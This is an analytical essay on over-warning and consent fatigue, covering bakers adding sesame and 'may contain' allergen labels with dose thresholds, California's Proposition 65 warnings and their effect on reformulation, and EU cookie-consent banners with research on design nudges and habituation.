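The American Bakers Association defended adding sesame as a matter of "consumer safety", according to Allergic Living's *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023). Bread that contains sesame and lists it is indeed safer for people with the allergy than bread with unpredictable, unlabeled traces of it. However, sesame-free bread would be safer still, and longtime customers may not reread the label after the recipe changes.

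The bakers' better argument is that the FDA has not said how much sesame is too much, so even a bakery that spends heavily on cleaning cannot show that it has done enough. Steven Gendel, a consultant who used to coordinate the FDA's work on food allergens, told Allergic Living that companies "don't know where they stand" on traces (*FDA Weighs Moving Food Allergen Warnings to Thresholds System*, 2026). Without a threshold, expensive cleaning still leaves some risk of a recall, which a bakery can eliminate at little cost by adding sesame.

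Allergy groups reply that other companies managed to keep sesame out. Califf's 2023 statement supports them. He said a number of manufacturers were setting aside whole facilities, or space and equipment within them, as sesame-free. The 182 removals also show that many products could be made without it.

Some bakeries may not have been able to do the same. A small bakery with one oven cannot reserve a plant for sesame, as a firm with several plants can. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues point out that size can also be a disadvantage, because large firms make more kinds of product and so have more chances for cross-contact. But this excuse is hard to accept from Bimbo, which calls itself the largest commercial baker in the United States and made some of the same breads without sesame at other plants.

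### "May contain": warning without changing the food

A "may contain sesame" label leaves the recipe unchanged, so a manufacturer can later simply drop the warning if it is unnecessary. In the United States these warnings are voluntary, and the FDA asks only that they be truthful and not replace proper allergen controls. Firms use them widely. Lewis and Starr (2026), in *FDA's Allergen Agenda Is Expanding*, attribute this to fear of liability if cross-contact harms a customer. But Gendel notes that a warning does not necessarily save a firm from a recall or a lawsuit, which helps to explain why a baker mainly worried about recalls might go further and add sesame.

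Allergic shoppers can't rely on either the presence or the absence of a voluntary warning. A British survey of 508 products, published in 2014, found that about 45% of samples carried a peanut warning but contained no detectable peanut. An FDA physician quoted in Allergic Living said that surveys have found milk in 70% of dark chocolate products, many of which carried no warning about it.

The British figure probably overstates the number of unnecessary warnings, because contamination is uneven. Suppose one packet in 20 contains a fragment of peanut. A warning on every packet would be justified, but a laboratory testing one packet would find nothing 95% of the time, and one testing two packets would find nothing 90% of the time. It would have to test 59 packets for a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one. Lewis and Starr report that, for the same reason, participants at the FDA's 2026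 meetings preferred checking how well a factory cleans its equipment to testing the finished food.

Many allergic shoppers also misread the warnings. Ruchi Gupta, a professor of pediatrics, told the FDA about a 2016 survey in which only about half of the people managing food allergies knew that the warnings were voluntary. Many thought that "may contain" and "manufactured in a facility" indicated different levels of risk, and used the wording to decide what was safe. But each manufacturer picks its own phrase, and the choice does not reflect a considered judgment about risk.

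*No more going nuts on food allergen labelling*, an article from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes how the overuse of allergen warnings leads some people to avoid food that would be safe for them and others to ignore the warnings and put themselves at risk. The legal scholar Besnoff, whom Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues cite, wrote in 2014 that a warning might indicate a real hazard or merely "a nervous legal department".

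### How a threshold for traces would work

Allergen thresholds are based on the dose that causes a reaction. The British Food Standards Agency defines the ED05 as the amount of an allergenic food's protein at which 5% of people with that allergy are predicted to have visible symptoms, such as a rash. If 1,000 people with a sesame allergy each ate that amount, about 50 would react. Fewer would react to a smaller amount, so 5% is the risk at the threshold, not the average risk of eating food without a warning.

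Regulators use this figure to set a reference dose, which is an amount of protein per meal. For sesame and peanut it is 2 milligrams, for wheat 5 and for crustaceans 200. A manufacturer then divides the reference dose by the weight of food that a person eats at one time:

action level (mg/kg) = reference dose (mg) ÷ portion (kg)

For a 50-gram bun, the action level for sesame protein is 2 milligrams ÷ 0.05 kilograms, or 40 milligrams per kilogram. For a 100-gram portion of bread, it is 20 milligrams per kilogram, because the person eats twice as much. A warning is due only if cross-contact could raise the food's sesame protein above that level.

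The Netherlands has made this approach an enforceable rule for food produced since 1 January 2026. Under the Ministry of Public Health, Welfare and Sport's *Policy Rule on Precautionary Labelling*, a manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment and may print a warning only if the result exceeds the reference dose. The manufacturer must also document that it took preventive measures first. The warning must say "may contain" or "not suitable for", followed by the allergen's name.

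The Dutch food authority can act against a missing warning because the food is unsafe, and against an unnecessary one because the label is misleading. In the United States, firms mostly worry about missing warnings. The Dutch rule makes an exception for small producers who sell directly to customers or to local shops. They may warn whenever their risk assessment shows that cross-contact is possible in practice, whatever the amount, so some over-warning can continue.

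The ministry's earlier reference doses, from 2016, used the ED01, the dose at which only 1% of allergic people react. It moved to the higher ED05 because the stricter limit reduced people's choice of food without a significant health benefit, since almost all reactions at the ED05 would be mild or moderate. Dutch patient organisations accepted the change. The ministry expected compliance to be expensive, and estimated that changing labels alone would cost a multinational €200,000 and a smaller firm €50,000.

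International guidance now follows the same principle. On 7 July 2026 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted guidelines that restrict these warnings to risks that remain after proper controls and a scientific assessment (FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance*). A firm should not warn about an amount at or below the action level, according to the food company Kerry's summary, *Codex Adopts New Guidance for “May Contains” Labelling* (2026). Countries are free to ignore the guidelines, although Kerry reports that the European Commission and the United Kingdom are considering rules of their own. Australia already has a voluntary scheme based on reference doses.

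The United States has discussed allergen thresholds for 20 years. In 2006, an FDA working group recommended basing any threshold on a quantitative risk assessment. When the agency asked for comments in 2012 and 2013, it received 405 submissions. More than half came from consumers who opposed thresholds, while industry groups uniformly supported them.

Opinion seems to have shifted since then. The FDA held a public meeting on 18 February 2026 and listening sessions over the next two days. Nearly 1,800 people registered and about 130 spoke, and the agency reported broad support for thresholds, according to Lewis and Starr. In written comments, the industry association FMI (2026) urged the FDA to go ahead. CSPI's *Virtual public meeting and listening session on food allergen thresholds* asked the agency to define the permitted warnings and to require a threshold-based risk assessment for each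 one. Attendees at such meetings are not a representative sample, however, and some parents remained opposed. One told the FDA that she did not know whether she would trust a threshold with her child's life.

Supporters also disagree about whether the system should be compulsory. FARE and several patient advocates want it to be, because under a voluntary system shoppers still could not tell whether a product without a warning had passed an assessment or had never been assessed.

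Several participants at the listening sessions cited sesame as a cautionary example. A threshold would have helped some of the bakeries that added sesame. Those that kept traces below 2 milligrams of protein per portion could have sold plain bread without a sesame label or fear of a recall. Bakeries that could not meet the limit would still have had a reason to add sesame, unless the FDA also accepted a truthful "may contain" label as a safe harbour.

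## Proposition 65: warning without knowing of a hazard

Proposition 65, California's law on toxic chemicals, penalises firms for omitting a required warning but not for giving an unnecessary one, so a firm can print a warning without knowing of any hazard in its product. The FDA, by contrast, objects when a bakery lists an allergen that is not in its bread.

California's voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986, by nearly two to one, after scares about toxic chemicals in drinking water. A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone to a chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*, a toxicology paper.

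### Why a warning is the safe choice

Proposition 65 requires a warning only when exposure exceeds a threshold. For a chemical that causes cancer, the threshold is the exposure that would cause one extra case among 100,000 people over a lifetime, according to *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, a defence of the law by a lawyer and a physician at Berkeley (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020). About 40,000 of any 100,000 Americans develop cancer anyway, so exposure at the threshold would raise that number to 40,001. For reproductive harm, the threshold is a thousandth of a dose that has no observable effect.

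If someone sues, the firm must prove that the exposure is below the threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) that this abandons the principle of "innocent until proven guilty".

The proof can be expensive. The thresholds are daily doses, but a laboratory measures how much of a chemical is in the product. The reproductive threshold for lead is half a microgram a day, so a firm that finds lead in a garden hose still has to estimate how much rubs off on people's hands and how much of that they swallow. By March 2019 the state had published 327 thresholds, some of them for the same chemical, for a list of more than 950 entries. Most entries therefore had no official threshold, and the two sides' experts had to argue in court about what the threshold should be.

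Anyone may sue after giving 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor is already pursuing the case. The penalty can reach $2,500 per violation, and a successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of it and can recover legal fees. California's attorney general argues that each exposure without a warning can count as a violation. On that reading, a firm that exposed 1,000 customers could owe $2.5 million, and the plaintiff would keep $625,000. Polsky and Schwarzman report more than 22,000 notices and 5,000 lawsuits by 2017, most of them from private enforcers.

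A firm can avoid all this by printing a warning. The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that administers the law, publishes safe-harbour wording. Firms may write their own warnings, but one defence lawyer told clients that any departure from the approved format was likely to bring a challenge.

A consultant told Polsky and Schwarzman's research team how his firm attracts clients. His pitch is that a company can pay a lawyer "48 grand" after someone finds a listed chemical in its product, or pay his firm the same amount to find out first. He leaves out a third option, printing the approved warning without investigating. This is by far the cheapest option if the warning deters few buyers.

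### A warning that named no chemical

For decades the typical warning said only that a product contained chemicals known to the State of California to cause cancer or reproductive harm. In 2016, OEHHA tried to make warnings more specific. Its new standard wording had to name at least one chemical for each kind of harm, such as formaldehyde for cancer and toluene for birth defects. Some businesses objected that the new wording would not fit on small products, so OEHHA added a short form that could read simply "WARNING: Cancer and Reproductive Harm", followed by a website address.

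The short form named no chemical, and OEHHA did not restrict it to small products. The reform was supposed to replace the blanket warning, but the short form preserved it. A firm had to know enough about its product to name a chemical in the full warning, but it could get the same legal protection from the short form without that knowledge.

OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021), which set out the agency's case for changing the rule, reports that firms put the short-form warning on refrigerators, washing machines, luggage, guitars and leaf blowers. One hunting and fishing retailer posted it at the entrance to a shop. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people making masks out of vacuum-cleaner filters wrote to ask which chemical the filters' warning referred to.

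Between January 2019 and March 2023, OEHHA sent 40 letters asking businesses about the exposures behind their warnings, 33 of them to businesses that used the short-form warning. Some replied in full or in part, and others did not respond. Most of the businesses did not identify an exposure that probably needed a warning, according to OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023), written for a second attempt at reform.

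An appliance manufacturer included the warning "out of an abundance of caution", explaining that many components were inside its machines, where the average customer might never be exposed to the chemicals. A guitar maker used the same phrase about two chemicals in its paint, although it did not expect normal playing to expose anyone to them. An office manager at a pet-bed company told a customer by telephone that nothing on the product could cause cancer, but that the company had to put the warning "on everything".

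The appliance and guitar makers warned customers defensively, even though they doubted that customers faced any exposure. The pet-bed company seems to have misunderstood the law, and clearer guidance alone might have corrected the mistake.

These letters are good evidence that firms print unnecessary warnings, but they cannot establish how often. OEHHA chose whom to write to, gave no figure for "the majority", and may have included firms that never replied.

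Shoppers may still learn something from warnings even if most are unnecessary. Polsky and Schwarzman point out that only a very small fraction of the products in a typical shop carry one. Suppose a shop sells 10,000 products, of which 200 need a warning. Warnings appear on 150 of those 200 and on 250 of the other 9,800. More than 60% of the warnings are unnecessary, yet a product with a warning has a 38% chance of needing it, compared with 2% for a product picked at random. Products that need a warning are about 29 times as likely to carry one as products that don't.

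If every refrigerator carries the warning, its likelihood ratio is 1 for a shopper choosing among refrigerators, however rare the warning is in the rest of the shop. Proposition 65 warnings can therefore be universal among the products a buyer is comparing, even though they are not universal in the market as a whole.

### Wolves and puppies

Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser criticise Proposition 65 warnings as "wolf or puppy" warnings, which don't distinguish serious risks from mild ones. Even when the law requires a warning, a product that adds a 1 in 90,000 risk of cancer carries the same words as one that adds a 1 in 900 risk. Mild risks are far more common than serious ones, so people who respond to every warning learn that it rarely matters, and they may then ignore it when the danger is serious. Robinson and colleagues want regulators to word warnings so that readers can at least tell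 serious risks from mild ones.

A single threshold also gives firms poor incentives. A manufacturer that cuts its product's cancer risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 has removed 98% of the risk, but the product is still above the threshold and needs the same warning. A competitor that goes from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 110,000 has achieved almost nothing for public health but can drop the warning.

Polsky and Schwarzman argue in the law's defence that its drafters intended the warning requirement chiefly to push businesses into designing safer products, rather than to inform shoppers. On this view, a crude warning can succeed if firms dislike it enough to remove the chemical. A graded warning would also cost more to produce, because a firm would have to estimate the size of the risk instead of assuming it was above the threshold.

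### Naming a chemical

OEHHA's reform aims to reduce unnecessary warnings but does not address the grading of risks. In 2021 the agency proposed requiring the short-form warning to name at least one chemical and restricting it to products with no more than five square inches of label space. It let the proposal lapse in May 2022 after running out of time to complete the process. The version it adopted in 2024 kept the naming requirement but dropped the size limit. According to OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024), the new short form is 8 to 14 words long, compared with 2 to 5 for the old one and 26 to 44 for the full warning.

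Firms have been able to use the new wording since 1 January 2025. They can't rely on the old wording for products made from 1 January 2028, but they may keep selling products they labelled before then.

OEHHA expects that some firms, when they have to name a chemical, will realise they have no reason to warn. This is plausible for a confused firm like the pet-bed company. But a frightened firm could name a common chemical such as lead on everything it sells, without testing for it, because Proposition 65 still has no penalty for an unnecessary warning. However, a customer or competitor can check a claim about lead, and "lead" on a pet bed would probably put off more buyers than the vaguer wording did.

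It is too early to tell which response will be more common. Firms can use the old wording until the end of 2027, and the first to switch are probably those that already knew which chemical to name. Seven commenters, mostly trade associations and manufacturers, told OEHHA that the requirement would effectively end the short form as originally intended, because some products had no room for a chemical's name. Their objection suggests that the change will burden them, but not that they had no chemical to name.

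Refrigerators made after January 2028 should provide a clearer test of whether manufacturers had been warning without a reason. If they had, many of the warnings should disappear. If the warnings remain and nearly all name the same few chemicals, manufacturers will be using a new blanket warning.

Better wording may not teach the public much. In a survey that OEHHA commissioned for the 2016 reform, 66% of people said a warning with named chemicals was more helpful than a general one, but people may not act on a warning they find helpful. In 2018 California added a website link to its Proposition 65 signs about alcohol, a change that also brought press coverage and stricter enforcement. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65 Warning* compared surveys from 2017, 2019 and 2020. It found that 41.6% of Californians knew that alcohol is linked to cancer, compared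 with 34.1% of other Americans, but found no evidence that the new signs had widened the gap. The older signs may have taught Californians something over three decades, though Californians also differ from other Americans in other ways.

### What firms say they changed

The best evidence for Proposition 65 concerns its upstream effect. Jennifer Ohayon, of the research group Silent Spring Institute, interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers for a study with Polsky and Schwarzman. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) summarises the results:

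- 78% of interviewees, or about 25 people, said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products.
- 81% of the manufacturers used the state's list to decide which chemicals to avoid.
- 63% of the manufacturers said the law also led to changes in products sold outside California.

Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* reports that 41% of interviewees went further than the law required, eliminating listed chemicals instead of reducing them to the threshold. One reason was that they did not know how an exposure threshold translated into a concentration in the product. The same uncertainty leads some other firms to warn about everything.

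Sources differ on what the 78% figure measures. In its summary, Silent Spring Institute says the law prompted "businesses" to reformulate, which could include an interviewee's competitors. Food Packaging Forum reports that the interviewees had reformulated their own products. Under either account, the figure does not mean that 78% of all firms selling in California have reformulated. Scientific American reports that the sample included top-earning brands and leading green cleaning brands, which are the firms most likely to have chemists and a reputation to protect.

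Interviews are still a good way to learn about motives. A manager can explain that a company dropped a solvent to avoid a warning, which the ingredient list would not show. But managers may prefer to talk about safer products than about unnecessary labels, and interviews cannot establish how many products changed, how far people's exposure fell or whether the firm would have made the change anyway.

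Polsky and Schwarzman give more detail from 17 interviews in 2018 and from company documents. The pharmacy chain CVS told suppliers that it would not accept products with a Proposition 65 warning if a safe and effective alternative gave customers the same experience. A household-products company bought a line of water repellents that contained a listed solvent, and eventually changed the formula so that it needed no warning. Another common effect was that retailers and manufacturers began asking their suppliers what was in the materials they bought, which many had not known before.

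The law also has effects that do not depend on warnings. Polsky and Schwarzman find that Proposition 65 lawsuits, or the science behind the law's list of chemicals, helped bring about restrictions on lead in jewellery and on phthalates, a family of plastic softeners, in toys. Other regulators and private certification schemes have adopted the list as a catalogue of chemicals to avoid.

Vinyl flooring shows how hard it is to assign credit for removing a chemical. Campaigners found a group of phthalates in 58% of flooring samples in 2015 and in none in 2018. Proposition 65 lawsuits in 2010 and 2011 had evidently not solved the problem. But California's decision in 2013 to list one of these phthalates gave campaigners an opportunity to press retailers, who then promised to stop selling flooring that contained them. The listing helped without shoppers needing to see a warning.

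An older comparison of factory emissions is stronger evidence because it includes emissions outside California and chemicals the law doesn't cover. Between 1986 and 1996, emissions of listed chemicals fell considerably more in California than nationwide, while emissions of unlisted chemicals showed no such difference. David Roe, the law's main author, reported the result, and Polsky and Schwarzman call it "proof positive". The result is impressive, but it doesn't show much about consumer products. Polsky and Schwarzman also describe their article as "intentionally lopsided" because it presents the law's benefits without weighing them against its costs.

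### Chemicals in people's bodies

If firms have removed listed chemicals, people should have less of them in their blood and urine. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with samples from a national health survey between 1999 and 2016. The study covered 37 chemicals, including 11 that California listed during those years and 11 related chemicals that it had not listed.

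For the 11 chemicals with data from before and after listing, Knox and colleagues compared how levels changed among Californians and among other Americans. Levels of several fell after listing, but they did not fall significantly more in California. For example, average levels of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics, were about a third lower after listing among Californians and about 40% lower among other Americans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

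This result could mean that Proposition 65 had little effect, or that it led firms to change products for the whole country, as many interviewees said. Comparing California with other states cannot distinguish these explanations, because a national reformulation would lower levels everywhere.

A comparison with unlisted chemicals helps a little. Levels generally fell across the country whether or not a chemical was on the list. Parabens, a group of preservatives in cosmetics, declined without a listing, probably because of consumer campaigns. Some of the close substitutes for listed chemicals, however, became more common:

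| Listed chemical | Level after listing | Substitute, not then listed | Level of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA (2013) | Down 15% | BPS | Up 20% |
| DnBP, a phthalate (2005) | Down by about a third | DiBP | Up 240% from 2001–02 to 2015–16 |
| DEHP, a phthalate (2003) | Down by about a third | DiNP | Rose until 2011–12, then fell 65% after its own listing in 2013 |

The "about a third" estimates are for people outside California, and the other figures are changes in the national median. The 15% and 20% figures compare 2013–14 with 2015–16.

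The pattern suggests that manufacturers replaced listed chemicals with similar ones that did not require a warning. It is the study's best sign that the list influenced them, but such substitutions also reduce the likely health benefit. The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* reports that firms usually reformulated without assessing the replacement's safety beyond avoiding other listed chemicals. California has since listed BPS too.

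Even the BPA case is uncertain. California listed BPA in 2013, withdrew the listing after a court case and listed it again in 2015. Firms have a year before they must warn, so the duty did not begin until 2016, the last year in the data. Some firms may have acted before then, but BPA already had a bad reputation, and the FDA had stopped authorising it in baby bottles in 2012.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that for all but a few chemicals, they could not determine whether Proposition 65 caused the changes. The regulator, OEHHA, is less cautious in *Informing Californians’ choices and reducing chemical exposures*, which states that the studies published in 2024 and 2025 "confirm" the law's positive effect. According to Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.*, some of the funding came from Proposition 65 settlement payments that plaintiffs had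 directed to the institute. This matters when supporters of the law interpret the measurements, but it is no reason to doubt the measurements themselves, which come from a federal survey.

### Which firms reformulate and which over-warn

OEHHA sent its letters mostly to firms already using the short form, while Ohayon interviewed large firms, many of which tried to avoid warnings. The two groups can respond to the same law in opposite ways because a warning hurts some firms far more than others.

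Suppose a warning would cost a shampoo maker $100,000 in sales and a refrigerator maker $1,000, and each could remove the listed chemical for $20,000. The shampoo maker would remove the chemical, and the refrigerator maker would print the warning. A former public enforcer of the law, quoted by Polsky and Schwarzman, describes a similar pattern. People ignore a generic sign on an office building, but they pay attention to a warning about lead in children's jewellery, so jewellery makers take the lead out.

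The cost of reformulation also varies. A cosmetics company can often replace one ingredient, but an appliance has hundreds of parts from many suppliers, and the listed chemical may be sealed inside a motor where nobody will touch it. Removing it would be expensive and protect no one. Small firms are also less able to investigate their products or get answers from suppliers.

A warning also does a firm less harm where buyers have seen it many times. A flooring company and an electronics manufacturer both told Polsky and Schwarzman's team that Californians had grown tired of the warnings, but that the warnings would alarm customers elsewhere. A firm that sells the same package everywhere therefore has a much stronger reason to reformulate than one that can confine the warning to California.

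Warning labels can therefore be useless to consumers and still lead firms to remove chemicals from their products, but over-warning could weaken this effect. Each unnecessary warning makes the next one less alarming, so firms lose less by printing it and have less reason to remove the chemical. The effect may have lasted this long partly because most of the firms' customers live outside California and have not yet learned to ignore the label.

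### The acrylamide ruling

American firms can also challenge a required warning in court if they think it is misleading. Baking, roasting or frying starchy foods produces acrylamide, which is also in roasted coffee. California listed acrylamide because it causes cancer in laboratory animals. Many people ridiculed a proposed cancer warning for coffee, and OEHHA exempted coffee in 2019, but sellers of other foods could still be sued.

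In May 2025 a federal judge ruled in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* that California could not require cancer warnings for acrylamide in food. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make firms say things, though courts are fairly lenient if the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial. The judge found that the acrylamide warning was neither, because scientists disagree about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in people and the warning would lead consumers to think the matter was settled. The warning also failed the stricter test that courts apply to other compelled commercial speech.

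The standard warning described the chemical as "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Polsky and Schwarzman explain that "known" is a legal term under Proposition 65, and that it covers many chemicals for which the only definitive proof comes from animals. The warning can therefore be legally correct and still mislead a shopper who gives "known" its ordinary meaning. In 2020 another judge of the same federal court had blocked the warning for the weedkiller glyphosate on similar grounds.

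These rulings limit what a state can force a firm to say, but an appliance maker, for example, may still print an unnecessary warning out of caution. Under the acrylamide decision, a legislature cannot assume that an unnecessary warning is harmless and require it just to be safe. A rule that made firms state a measured fact, such as the amount of acrylamide in a portion, would probably be easier to defend than one that made them state a disputed conclusion.

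Supporters of Proposition 65 have reason to worry about this test, because an industry could escape a warning by keeping a scientific dispute alive. Polsky and Schwarzman complain that opponents of the law object to any warning about a risk that is not beyond scientific doubt. Evidence of cancer in humans can take decades to collect, so California lists chemicals based on animal studies instead of waiting. The state can still publish its own concerns about acrylamide, but manufacturers would no longer face the pressure of having to put the warning on their packets.

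## Cookie consent: asking every visitor every time

A cookie is a small piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. Some cookies keep a visitor logged in or store the contents of a shopping basket. Others let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites and record what its owner reads and buys. European law requires websites to ask permission before they use advertising cookies. People now see this request so often that many answer it without thinking.

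### Why so many sites ask

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 at first let websites store cookies if they explained what the cookies were for and gave visitors a right to refuse. A 2009 amendment required sites to get consent first, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. Under Article 5(3), a site needs consent to store or read anything on a visitor's device unless doing so is "strictly necessary", as with a login cookie.

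The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a stricter standard for consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) explains that visitors must agree freely, by a clear action, to a specific purpose that they know about.

A site that uses only necessary cookies does not need a banner, but most commercial sites have a strong reason to use other cookies too. In a lobbying paper, Google cites research finding that advertising space sells for 50% to 60% less without valid consent. Asking visitors for consent costs a site almost nothing. A firm that prints a Proposition 65 warning mainly hopes to avoid a lawsuit, whereas a website also earns money when a visitor consents.

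Cookie banners therefore spread quickly, from 46.1% of popular European websites in January 2018 to 62.1% after the GDPR took effect, according to Utz and colleagues. Over the same period, the number of outside companies whose services ran on European websites barely changed. Proposition 65 led some manufacturers to reformulate their products, but the GDPR had little comparable effect because most sites added a consent request and kept their trackers.

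Article 5(3) applies to non-essential cookies whether or not they contain personal data. A village newspaper that uses cookies only to count its readers may therefore need the same kind of banner as a site that shares data with hundreds of advertisers. Visitors cannot tell from the presence of a banner how closely a site will track them.

### A true request and an automatic answer

Unlike a sesame label on sesame-free bread, a cookie banner can be accurate in every detail, and can even name each company that would receive the data. But asking every visitor every time makes their answers less reliable. A click on "Accept" is supposed to show that the visitor agrees to this use of their data, but it shows this only if people who object usually click something else.

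The likelihood ratio can measure how much clicking "Accept" just to dismiss the banner weakens consent as evidence of what visitors want. Suppose that 10 of every 100 visitors don't mind tracking and 90 object to it. If 9 of the 10 accept and only 9 of the 90 do, the acceptance rate is nine times as high among the willing, and half of all acceptances are genuine. Now suppose that 72 of the 90 objectors click "Accept" to make the banner go away. The ratio falls to 1.1, and only 9 of the 81 acceptances come from people who don't mind. The website's operator has a record of consent from 81 visitors, but the chance that any one of them doesn't mind tracking is 11%, barely above the 10% for all visitors.

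The privacy group noyb believes the actual situation is about this bad. It says only 3% to 10% of people want tracking, depending on the study, while the industry gets consent rates of up to 90%. But noyb campaigns against tracking, and the 90% is the top of a range.

### Most banners break the rules

Many banners do not meet the legal standard. Utz and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,000 notices from the most popular websites in the EU in August 2018. Only 4.2% offered a visible choice, 68% had a single button such as "OK", and the rest only announced that the site used cookies. More than half were designed to steer visitors towards accepting, for example by colouring the accept button or ticking boxes in advance, and 45.5% described the purpose in generic terms such as "to improve user experience".

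Later audits also found low compliance. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) examined popular British websites that used one of five leading consent tools and found that 11.8% met a minimum reading of the law. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025) cites a newer audit of the 10,000 most popular European websites, which found fully compliant banners on fewer than 15%. The two audits covered different sites, so the small difference is not evidence of progress.

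Websites that offer a button for refusing cookies may still steer visitors towards accepting them. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of the top 500 German websites, which found that 86% of those with such a button used visual tricks to favour acceptance. Refusing may also have no effect. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that sites often install tracking cookies before the visitor has answered, and that many continue to collect data after a refusal.

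Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, blames weak enforcement by underfunded data protection authorities and, as an underlying cause, the profit that websites make when visitors consent. The consent tools that websites buy also contribute. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, reports that 38% of consent tools could not produce a banner without some nudge towards consent.

### How layout changes the answer

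Utz and colleagues ran the largest field experiment described here. Over four months, they showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. They varied the banner's position for 14,135 visitors, the choices and nudges for 36,530, and the wording for 32,225.

Visitors were most likely to respond to a banner at the bottom left of the screen. More of them accepted cookies when given a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category of cookie or each company separately. Nudges had a large effect. When the banner left every box unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for all purposes. A link to the privacy policy did not make visitors more likely to respond.

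The 0.1% figure does not show how many visitors were willing to accept tracking, because they had to tick several boxes to allow everything. This layout favoured refusal, much as pre-ticked boxes favour acceptance. Some visitors who consented had misunderstood the choice. In a follow-up survey of just over 100 visitors, a common reason for accepting was the belief that the site would not work otherwise.

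The most important feature of a consent banner is a reject button on the first screen. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* showed the same people some banners with equally prominent "Accept all" and "Reject all" buttons and others with only "Accept all". Removing the reject button raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, but *SoK* puts the effect at 20 to 30 points.

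Outside experiments, most people do not make a choice on consent banners. *Senseful Consense* reports one set of results in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. Of those who clicked one of the two main buttons, 83% accepted. In a survey the paper cites, 33% of people said they customised their choices. The two groups are different, but the gap between 0.4% and 33% suggests that people overstate how careful they are.

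### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Researchers have studied it more thoroughly with computer warnings and medical alerts than with cookie banners.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings less and less over time, but the decline was much smaller in a group whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Both groups had the same chance to learn that the warnings were usually harmless, so the difference points to habituation.

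Evidence from medicine is more mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied computer reminders sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. The number of alerts during a visit seems to have mattered more than months of exposure.

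In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied the wording and buttons of a consent box shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the box resembled a software licence agreement, which people routinely click through. They had chosen to install the tool, so they probably cared more than most people about their data. The result suggests that people can learn to accept one kind of request by habit and carry that habit over to another.

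The phone study is probably the closest parallel to cookie banners, because both involve a request for permission and nothing visible happens after the person agrees. The comparison calls for caution for two reasons. A security warning usually has a right answer, but a cookie banner asks for a preference, so a person who always accepts may simply have made up their mind. Cookie banners also already look different from one website to the next, so varying their appearance may do less to keep people alert than it did with phone warnings.

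### Is misleading design the real problem?

noyb's chair, Max Schrems, offers a rival explanation. He argues that the tracking industry created the banners and wants to keep them so that it can manipulate people's choices. If this is the whole story, a law against misleading design would be enough, and people could go on answering banners honestly however many they saw.

The effect of leaving the reject button off the first screen is strong evidence that design matters. It also fits the view that people hardly pay attention. A visitor who had thought about tracking and decided against it would look for the reject button on the second screen. Hiding the button is so effective at getting consent because most visitors click whatever is nearest.

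Experiments that make refusing as easy as accepting can better separate the two explanations. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes two. In the first, 228 people visited eight invented news websites, each with a different combination of three nudges towards consent, including one site with none. Most people agreed to every request, whatever the design. The second experiment, with 255 people, used nudges towards refusal. Selecting refusal in advance, or making acceptance more laborious, led more people to refuse.

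These results suggest that many people accept cookies out of habit. Nudging them to accept therefore changes little, while nudging them to refuse can break the habit. But a visitor who refuses because the box for refusing was already ticked has not made a considered choice either.

The first experiment also helps explain why studies of layout disagree. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a survey's warning that many such studies had small samples and participants already used to clicking "Accept". These experiments measure how a design affects people whom earlier banners have trained.

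Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing consent*, tested cookie banners during people's ordinary browsing. When no option was hidden, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Putting an option behind extra clicks strongly reduced its use, as in other studies. Fair design therefore changes the answers but does not bring acceptance close to the 3% to 10% of people who, according to noyb, want tracking. Some of the remaining acceptances must come from habit or impatience, unless noyb's figure is too low, which is quite possible. Some people may also accept because they are indifferent to tracking, even though they don't want it.

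Farronato and colleagues also estimated that better banners would help users much less than a single choice in the browser, because even a fair banner takes time to answer on every site. Bruegel also concludes that a fully compliant system would still tire people out. It adds that yes-or-no shortcuts lead some users to share more than they would like and others to share less.

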